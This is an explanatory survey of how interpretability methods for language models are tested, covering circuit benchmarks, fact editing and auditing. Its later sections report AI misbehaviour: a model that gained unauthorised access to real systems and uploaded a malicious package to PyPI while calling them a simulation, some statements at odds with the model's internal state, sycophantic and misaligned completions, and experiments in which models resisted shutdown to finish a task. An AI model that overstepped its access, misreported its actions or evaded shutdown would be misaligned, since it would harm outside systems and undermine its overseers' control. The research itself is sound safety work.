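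Other researchers have found that ROAR scores can mislead. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the positions of the missing pixels give the retrained network an extra clue. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry heat maps, which also affects a later variant of the test.

ROAR would require training a large language model from scratch for every method and deletion level, which would be prohibitively expensive. It also scores each method over a whole dataset, so we can't use it to check whether the explanation of a single prediction is right.

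### Agreement with people

In each ERASER dataset, people have highlighted the words or sentences that support the right answer. These annotators mostly agreed with one another. Their average agreement ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 on the six datasets where DeYoung and colleagues report it, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The table compares attention weights, LIME and random scores. Agreement with people is measured by the area under a precision-recall curve, which is high when a method gives its highest scores to the text that people highlighted.

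| Dataset | Agreement with people: attention / LIME / random | Comprehensiveness: attention / LIME / random |
|---|---|---|
| Medical trials | 0.506 / 0.014 / 0.014 | −0.002 / 0.006 / −0.001 |
| Film reviews | 0.417 / 0.280 / 0.259 | 0.129 / 0.187 / 0.058 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.244 / 0.208 / 0.186 | 0.036 / 0.213 / 0.029 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.395 / 0.513 / 0.357 | 0.105 / 0.437 / 0.081 |

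Attention agreed best with the human highlights on five of the seven datasets, but never had the highest comprehensiveness. The most striking case was the medical trials, where attention matched the human highlights far better than chance, yet deleting the words it selected made no difference to the prediction. The model did poorly on this dataset, so it may not have relied on much of the text. A test against human highlights, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, would have ranked attention first.

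### When methods disagree

Methods often give different results for the same prediction. Jain and Wallace found only weak agreement between attention and gradients, and Bogdan and colleagues found little agreement between two measures of sentence importance.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. Leave-one-out and Shapley values give different scores to two redundant words, but both calculations are correct, and the difference shows that the words are redundant. But if two methods are meant to estimate the same quantity, such as the effect of ablating a head, and they disagree, at least one must be wrong. A researcher can check both by ablating the head.

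Agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence that they are right if they share a flaw. For example, gradient norm and gradient times input both give a near-zero score to a word whose effect has saturated, even if the prediction depends on that word.

Averaging several heat maps makes sense only if they measure the same thing. An attention weight and a leave-one-out score measure different things, so their average has no clear meaning.

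### Random networks as a control

A method that explains what a network has learned should produce a different explanation when the network has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues used this idea to test image heat maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in only one layer at a time, and compared the heat maps before and after.

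Gradients pass the weight-randomisation test on a linear model $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, because the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, which changes with the weights. An edge detector would fail, because its output depends only on the picture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that some heat maps still looked plausible after randomisation.

Later work made these results harder to interpret. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome depends on how the researcher randomises the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that it also depends on the data. When a picture contains one object on an empty background, even a random network may produce a heat map that outlines the object. In pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, plain gradients and guided backpropagation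 both passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

Passing the test also doesn't show that a method describes the model correctly. A program that used the network's weights to generate meaningless scores would pass, since new weights would give new scores. The test can still detect a method that ignores the model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends the idea beyond heat maps. Its title comes from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for the many comparisons it made.

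The paper reproduces this result using the language model BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in the activations correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% significance level, and a probe predicted sentiment with some success. A correction for multiple comparisons deals with the correlations. The probe's success is harder to deal with, because a random network still gives different activations for "awful" and "wonderful", so a classifier can learn to tell them apart. The probe's accuracy shows that the activations contain information about sentiment, even though the network has learned nothing about it.

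The remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and see whether the real one does better. If $B$ copies produce $b$ results at least as strong as the original, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Researchers can also randomise a single block, randomly rotate the residual stream, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version of the model. Each control rules out a different alternative, and several need at most one extra run of the model.

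### Explanations as estimates

The same paper argues that controls alone are a low bar, and that researchers should treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. They would first say which questions about the network the explanation $e$ has to answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure errors. The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

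For the Mary and John task, one question $q$ might be what the logit difference would be if we ablated head 9.9. If the true answer is 2.5 and a proposed circuit implies 2.0, the error $D$ could be 0.5. Averaging these errors over many ablations gives the circuit's score.

This framing separates four reasons for a bad explanation:

- The sample may be too small or noisy.
- No explanation of the allowed kind may fit the network well.
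- Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well.
- The measurement may not concern the claim at all, as when a probe's accuracy becomes evidence of what the network computes.

More data helps only with the first.

A researcher could still choose questions or allowed explanations that favour a preferred result. The paper acknowledges this and recommends only that researchers report their choices. It also exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses. Even someone who finds the formal framework unnecessary can easily accept the practical demands for controls and error estimates.

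### Planted shortcuts

Another approach is to create a case where the answer is known. In 2022, Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues proposed testing explanations of text classifiers by planting a shortcut in the training data. For example, a researcher inserts a made-up word into some of the training texts so that it always appears with the same label, then trains a model on the data. If the model follows the made-up word on new texts, a good explanation should give that word the highest score. Some popular methods did badly even on the simplest shortcuts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used hidden instructions in a similar way to test ContextCite.

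The evidence is more direct than a deletion score because the researcher controls what the model learns. But the second step is essential, because a planted word is the right answer only if the model uses it. A single conspicuous word is also easy to find, so a method that finds it may still fail on a prediction that depends on weak clues spread over a paragraph.

### Networks with a known circuit

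Researchers can also test methods for finding components on models whose workings are already known. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so its user knows what every part does. The networks in InterpBench are instead trained to implement a circuit chosen in advance.

Even then, the right answer can be ambiguous. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) studied a Tracr network that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge from the input to an attention head is used only to provide each token's position. Replacing the edge's activation with zeros destroys this information, but using the activation from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every prompt.

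Earlier work had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit, but had tested search algorithms that relied on activations from other prompts. The algorithms left the edge out, which was counted as an error. When Miller and colleagues changed the correct circuit to match the type of ablation, and had every algorithm score edges rather than whole components, all three algorithms recovered the circuits perfectly. Even in a hand-written network, then, which edges matter depends on what the researcher means by removing an edge.

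### How testing choices change a circuit's score

The same problem affects circuits in trained models. Miller and colleagues list six choices that a researcher makes when testing a circuit:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components or the edges between them
- what value to put in
- which token positions to change
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

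They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

They then varied these choices for the Mary and John circuit. Wang and colleagues had ablated components at specific positions, using average activations, and reported a recovered share of 87%. Ablating edges instead gave substantially higher scores, with a median well above 100%. Using activations from other prompts instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating every token position. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages.

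A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 90%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and the second gives their circuit a much higher score.

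For explaining a single prediction, the variation between prompts is a more serious problem. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model barely distinguishes the two names. The circuit also scored consistently higher when the recipient came second in the opening clause. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average, but not on many individual prompts.

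Some of these choices have a right answer. If a researcher describes a circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, the test should ablate edges at those positions. Other choices depend on what the researcher wants to explain. Ablating with zeros requires the circuit to include whatever makes the model predict a name at all, while ablating with averages tests only the choice between names.

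### The MIB benchmark

Methods can at least be compared fairly when they are tested in the same way. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), provides standard prompts, counterfactual prompts and scores. Its main tasks are Mary and John sentences, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. A private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

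One part of the benchmark tests methods that search for circuits. It uses the same recovered share as other circuit studies, with $f(C) = 0$ when a circuit $C$ does no better than the fully ablated model and $f(C) = 1$ when it matches the full model. The score of one circuit depends on how many edges the researcher keeps, so Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarise the curve with two areas:

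$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

$C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the edges. Components that help the model prefer the right answer raise CPR, so higher is better. CMD measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the model's, so 0 is best. If $f$ were 0.5 over half the range of circuit sizes and 1.5 over the other half, CPR would be 1.0, the same as for a perfect match, but CMD would be 0.5.

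The table gives some of the CMD results. The last column shows how often a method ranks a true edge above a false one in a network with a built-in circuit, so higher is better and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
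| EAP, average activations | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| EAP, counterfactual activations | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, path between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, path between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The learned mask method gives each edge a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts these numbers to preserve the output with as few edges as possible. The information flow routes method uses no interventions and keeps an edge when the vector a component writes closely resembles the vector the next component receives.

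Gradient-based attribution and learned masks did best on circuits. The version of EAP-IG that follows a path between the two inputs had the best average on both CPR and CMD. Patching every edge exactly did worse than its approximations on two of the three tasks, and worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is partly because exact patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. Exact patching also tests each edge separately, so its results may not predict the effect of removing many edges together.

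EAP with counterfactual activations beat EAP with average activations on the three ordinary tasks, but not on the known circuit (last column). The benchmark ablates with counterfactual activations, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this favours methods that do the same. The known circuit is a single case, but scores on it don't depend on the choice of ablation in the same way.

CMD also gives little weight to small circuits. A method that recovered nothing with fewer than 1% of the edges would raise its CMD by only 0.01, because those sizes make up 1% of the range. For the same reason, random circuits score about 0.75 and not 1. If they recover nothing up to half the edges, and the calculation then draws a straight line to the full model, the area is 0.5 + 0.25. A method can therefore have a low CMD and still need far more edges than a person could examine.

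### The 2025 shared task

The organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited teams to improve on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight circuit methods from three teams.

One team averaged the edge scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG and combined them with a learned mask. Averaging makes sense because all the scores estimate the importance of the same edges. On the Mary and John task with GPT-2 small, this combination reached a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the best single version of EAP-IG. But a CPR of 2.43 means the circuits preferred the right name more than twice as strongly as the model did. They contain components that help the model but don't show how strongly it prefers the name.

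Another team repeatedly resampled the training prompts and discarded edges whose average effect changed sign between samples. Combined with a better way of choosing the final edges, this gave some of the best CMD scores, though the improvements were usually about 0.01. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, the score was much worse than EAP's (0.45 compared with 0.09). Removing inconsistent edges makes sense for describing a task on average, but it is riskier for explaining one prediction, because an edge that helps on some prompts and hurts on others may be the reason for that prediction.

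### Finding variables inside a vector

The other part of MIB tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular piece of information. A researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that the model might use. For addition, the algorithm could add the last digits, store whether to carry a one, and then add the tens. It would carry a one for 17 + 25 but not for 30 + 47, so replacing the stored carry for 17 + 25 with the one for 30 + 47 would change its answer from 42 to 32.

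The researcher then makes the matching change in the model by patching the part of the vector that supposedly stores the carry. If the model also answers 32, this supports the hypothesis. The score is the percentage of such swaps on which the model and the algorithm agree.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of the vector to patch. It starts with a few random directions at right angles to one another, which form the columns of a matrix $R$. For the original activation $h$ and the counterfactual activation $h'$, the patched vector is

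$$\tilde{h} = h + R R^{\top}(h' - h)$$

With a single direction, this is ordinary subspace patching. Gradient descent then adjusts the directions until the patched model gives the answers the algorithm predicts. The researcher then tests these directions on new pairs of prompts.

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with methods that choose from a fixed set of units, either the entries of the vector (which they call neurons) or the features of a sparse autoencoder. The table gives the average percentage over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

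| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option, colour questions, Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Position of the right option, science questions, Gemma-2 | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Country of a city, Gemma-2 | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Carried one, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

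DAS did best overall, and autoencoder features generally did no better than neurons, which here means entries of the hidden vector. The comparison doesn't show how autoencoder features compare with the activations of MLP neurons, which Arora and colleagues used in their circuits.

No method clearly found the carried 1, and the results for Gemma-2 were at chance. The models may store it in a form these methods can't detect, or they may not carry at all. The second possibility would fit the two separate paths Haiku used for addition, although Haiku is a different model.

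DAS is trained to maximise the same score that the benchmark reports, though on separate examples, which makes its success less surprising. It also needs a starting hypothesis about the algorithm the network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that a high score for one algorithm doesn't rule out a high score for an incompatible one, and that a flexible enough search can find a match even if the network doesn't use the algorithm.

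The warning applies more strongly to the 2025 shared task, where one team made significant gains on this part of the benchmark by dividing up the vector non-linearly. Non-linear methods can represent variables that DAS would miss, but they also make it easier to find a spurious match. The gains would therefore be more convincing if the same methods failed on a network with random weights.

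## Using localisation to edit, debug and audit models

If an explanation correctly locates the cause of a behaviour, it should help someone change that behaviour or decide what to do about it. Practical use is therefore a good test of localisation, provided that researchers compare the results with those of a simpler method, such as editing random layers or rewording the prompt. Many studies omit this comparison.

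### Editing a fact where the model seems to store it

Meng and colleagues linked factual recall to the middle MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL using causal tracing, which adds noise to a fact's subject and then restores clean activations. They based an editing method, ROME, on this result. ROME could, for example, make a model complete "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Sweden". It changes a single weight matrix in one MLP block. The change alters the block's output only to the extent that its neurons' activations point in one chosen direction.

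One would expect such an edit to work best at the layer that stores the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They edited each fact at nine different layers and measured success by

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

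where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88/0.98, or 0.90.

They then used linear regression to predict the rewrite score from the layer, the tracing effect at that layer, or both. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly less well on facts with larger tracing effects at that layer.

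These first figures slightly exaggerate the case because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left very little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held where success varied more. Hase and colleagues tested MEMIT, which spreads ROME's update over several layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. They also tried other editing goals, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident in it. Across these conditions, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and the tracing effect added at most a further 3.2%.

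The clearest positive relationship between tracing results and editing success came from a task designed to resemble causal tracing, in which the edit forces the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject. This task has little practical use, and even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing are different problems. Causal tracing shows where information about Spain is present as the model processes the prompt. An edit only has to add enough information about Sweden to override the information about Spain, and can do so before or after the layers that normally supply the right answer. If they are right, causal tracing can be accurate and still not help in choosing which layer to edit. Alternatively, causal tracing may identify the wrong components, in which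 case a better localiser might help.

Both readings weaken the evidence researchers often use to check a localisation, which is that changing the identified component changes the behaviour. If editing almost any layer would have worked, success at the chosen layer does not confirm the localisation. Researchers also need to show that edits elsewhere work less well.

### Editing the layers that look facts up

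In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) defend the second reading. They argue that methods based on changes in the output tend to pick out components that turn a fact into an answer of the required form. Editing those components may stop the model from using the fact to answer one kind of question but not others. They therefore edited earlier MLP layers, which add the fact to the model's representation of the subject.

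For a dataset of athletes and their sports, they trained probes to read the sport from each layer's activations and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. Probes don't suit facts with many possible answers, so for those they used path patching to find the MLP blocks that influence the answer through the components that write it.

They then fine-tuned only the chosen layers of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so that the models gave the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes but kept their other knowledge. For comparison, they fine-tuned components chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching or at random, as well as all the MLP blocks and the whole model.

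Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions, beating the other selections by more than 40%. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Random guessing among the three sports would get about a third right, so the 63% overstates how much survived, though guessing alone wouldn't produce it.

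The advantage did not hold in every task. For instance, most selections did about equally well at changing the sport of every basketball player. The retraining test was informative only for the scattered athletes, because in the other tasks the models relearned the facts either too easily or hardly at all, whichever layers had been edited. Guo and colleagues also found that probes could still recover the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly after edits guided by causal tracing, but less well after edits to the lookup layers. This is weaker support, because similar probes were used to choose the lookup layers.

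The two studies are compatible. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact shows where to edit that fact. Guo and colleagues chose one set of layers for a whole group of facts, then judged the edits by how well they lasted. Localisation beat the simpler alternatives in the second study, but it required an account of how recall works and much manual analysis, not just a ranking by effect on the output.

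### Patching weights instead of activations

A component whose activation matters may only be passing on a signal from earlier layers, so changing its weights may be a poor way to change the behaviour. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this by copying the weights of one head or neuron from a model fine-tuned to follow instructions into its base model, then running the patched model on the same prompt.

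To measure the effect, they first compute a direction that represents an instruction, such as writing only in capital letters, by averaging the difference between the tuned model's residual stream with and without the instruction. They then measure how much more closely the tuned model's stream matches this direction than the base model's does. A component's score is the share of this gap that the copied weights close, averaged over prompts, similar to the recovery score in activation patching.

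On the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, weight patching mostly selected neurons in early layers, while activation patching selected attention heads in the middle layers. Ablating a few of those heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them to the base model helped little. Ablating the early neurons also damaged performance, and restoring them to the base model improved it. Sun and colleagues interpret this to mean that early neurons create a signal for the instruction, middle heads collect and route it, and later neurons turn it into text. When they traced back from the heads, they found many of the same early neurons, which supports this account.

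The exact calculation, which copies neurons one at a time, took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for a 13-billion-parameter one. A gradient approximation took 6 and 28 seconds respectively. It found 80% of the exact method's top 1,000 neurons in the smaller model but only 49% in the larger one.

Sun and colleagues tested the scores in practice by using them to merge models specialised in code, mathematics and instructions. They gave each model more influence over the components where its training seemed to matter most. The table shows average results across six benchmarks.

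| Specialists merged | Plain average of weights | Best other method | Guided by weight patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and instructions | 34.05 | 34.53 | 37.75 |
| Code and mathematics | 29.79 | 33.74 | 33.16 |
| Instructions and mathematics | 34.61 | 36.74 | 37.65 |
| All three | 33.41 | 36.99 | 37.79 |

Weight patching came first in three of the four cases, but only because of its results on one benchmark, IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check. The six tasks in the localisation experiments also came from IFEval. If we average only the other five benchmarks, an existing merging method does better in all four cases. The scores therefore seem to help preserve the behaviour they were designed to locate, but not to improve merging in general.

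The method also needs two versions of a model, so it shows which changes from fine-tuning support a behaviour rather than everything a single model uses to produce it. Sun and colleagues left out the remaining IFEval tasks because they couldn't find reliable directions for them.

### Finding features behind misaligned answers

Developers often want to know why a model sometimes gives a bad answer to a prompt it can also answer well. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied this at OpenAI with an autoencoder of about 2 million features. Their team had previously compared a model's feature activations before and after problematic training. That approach needs two closely related models, and the features that change most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour.

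The newer method uses pairs of good and bad answers that one model gave to the same prompt. For feature $i$ at prompt token $t$, it uses the gradient estimate from attribution patching to predict how much replacing the feature with its average would raise the model's loss on an answer, or in other words make that answer less likely:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a) \cdot d_i\big)$$

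Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $a_t$ is the activation, $\bar a$ is its average over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss. The method averages these estimates over the prompt and subtracts the good answer's average from the bad answer's.

Both answers follow the same prompt, so the prompt activations are identical and only the gradients differ. The score therefore compares two whole answers in the way that the logit difference compares two names. It shows which parts of the model's representation of the prompt favour the bad answer over the good one.

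The first test used a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, which had also become misaligned on unrelated subjects. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of answers and selected the 100 features with the largest differences. They suppressed each feature in the misaligned model, activated it in a well-behaved model, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. They repeated the procedure on 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

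In both cases, attribution found more features that could increase or decrease the bad behaviour than comparing activations between models did, and the average effects were larger. The same feature ranked first both times. It is associated with outrage and extreme rhetoric, and activating it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

So attribution beat a simpler way of choosing features, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not compare it with methods that use no features, such as searching the training data. Their test also shows that a feature can produce the behaviour when a researcher forces it to be active, but not that it produced a particular answer. As with circuits, averaging over many pairs can hide a feature that was decisive in only one pair.

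### Explaining incidents

Developers have begun to use these methods when assessing new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments with attribution graphs, autoencoder features and activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations). Its case studies cover behaviours such as misreporting a tool's results and unexpectedly switching languages. The card also examines emotion-related features during "answer thrashing" and other reasoning difficulties. However, its primary evidence on alignment is behavioural, including automated audits of thousands of transcripts.

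According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company used gradient attribution to find the autoencoder features with the most causal importance. The labels on these features include "avoiding suspicion" and "security bypass". Such labels are easy to over-interpret, because a feature that responds to text about avoiding suspicion may be active when the model is trying to avoid suspicion or when it is considering whether someone else is.

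A more detailed case comes from Anthropic's assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its environment as a simulation.

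The company at first accepted this reasoning. But the model might have attacked whether or not it believed the systems were real. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers edited the evidence in the transcript and reran the model from that point. Stronger signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model were also much more likely to recognise a real system when shown individual results from the incident without the earlier context.

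Analyses of the model's activations added little to this. Anthropic says they "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state indicated. Editing the transcript gave clearer evidence and needed no access to the network's internals.

Rerunning a transcript can also show how typical an outcome was. In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack immediately after realising that its targets were real. In most reruns it continued, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the original transcript that the model generally stops once it realises this.

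### Apparent resistance to shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. This could be evidence of a drive for self-preservation, or the models might have been unsure which of two instructions mattered more. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested these explanations by changing the prompt.

In their version of the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran a command to get each of a series of easy maths problems. Partway through, it received a warning that the next request would shut it down and prevent it from submitting its answers. The table shows the share of 1,000 runs in which the model made the request straight away.

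| Situation | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instructions about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to comply with a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that complying takes precedence over the task | 100% |
| As above, but the shutdown also wipes the model and makes way for a newer one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task, with no rule about precedence | 100% |

The researchers counted any other action as non-compliance, including submitting answers early, so the 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the other 93% of runs. Still, the pattern fits a conflict between instructions. A strong drive for self-preservation should have been clearest when the model faced replacement. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three situations.

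With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The result also depends on the prompt's exact wording. Palisade's own clarifications reduced resistance without eliminating it, and the DeepMind team confirmed that those prompts worked less well than their own. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, found that behaviour depended on how clear the instruction was and where it appeared. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, even though developers normally put their most important instructions there.

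Critics reply that the simpler explanation isn't very reassuring, because a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is reasoning in the way safety researchers have long warned about. Almost any task could lead to the same conclusion. The DeepMind team agrees that unclear instructions could cause real accidents, but claims only that this experiment provides little evidence of a drive that persists whatever the model's instructions are. They supported this claim by reading the model's reasoning and editing its prompts, without locating anything inside the network.

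### Do explanations help people?

Early experiments were encouraging. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed its predictions to 27 students who had taken a machine-learning course. At first, 10 trusted the classifier, but only 3 did after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. However, the study had no control group that got more time or more examples instead of explanations, and snow is an unusually easy clue to spot.

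Later studies used stricter comparisons. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal asked people to predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations of its behaviour. LIME clearly improved people's predictions for tabular data but not for text. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them.

Explanations can also make errors harder to catch. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied people who worked with an AI system on sentiment classification and law-school admission questions. Adding explanations did not improve people's results compared with showing only the system's confidence, but it made them more likely to accept the system's recommendations, including wrong ones.

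Yin and Neubig's contrastive explanations did better, helping people in a user study guess which of two words a language model would give the higher probability. This task is narrower than spotting an error because people only have to choose between two given answers.

In 2022, Siddhant Arora and colleagues asked people to edit hotel reviews so that a classifier would become less confident in its prediction of whether they were fake. For a classifier based on BERT, popular local explanations helped no more than having no explanation. People did much better when they saw which words mattered overall to a simple linear model trained to imitate the classifier, which roughly described the classifier's general behaviour instead of explaining individual predictions.
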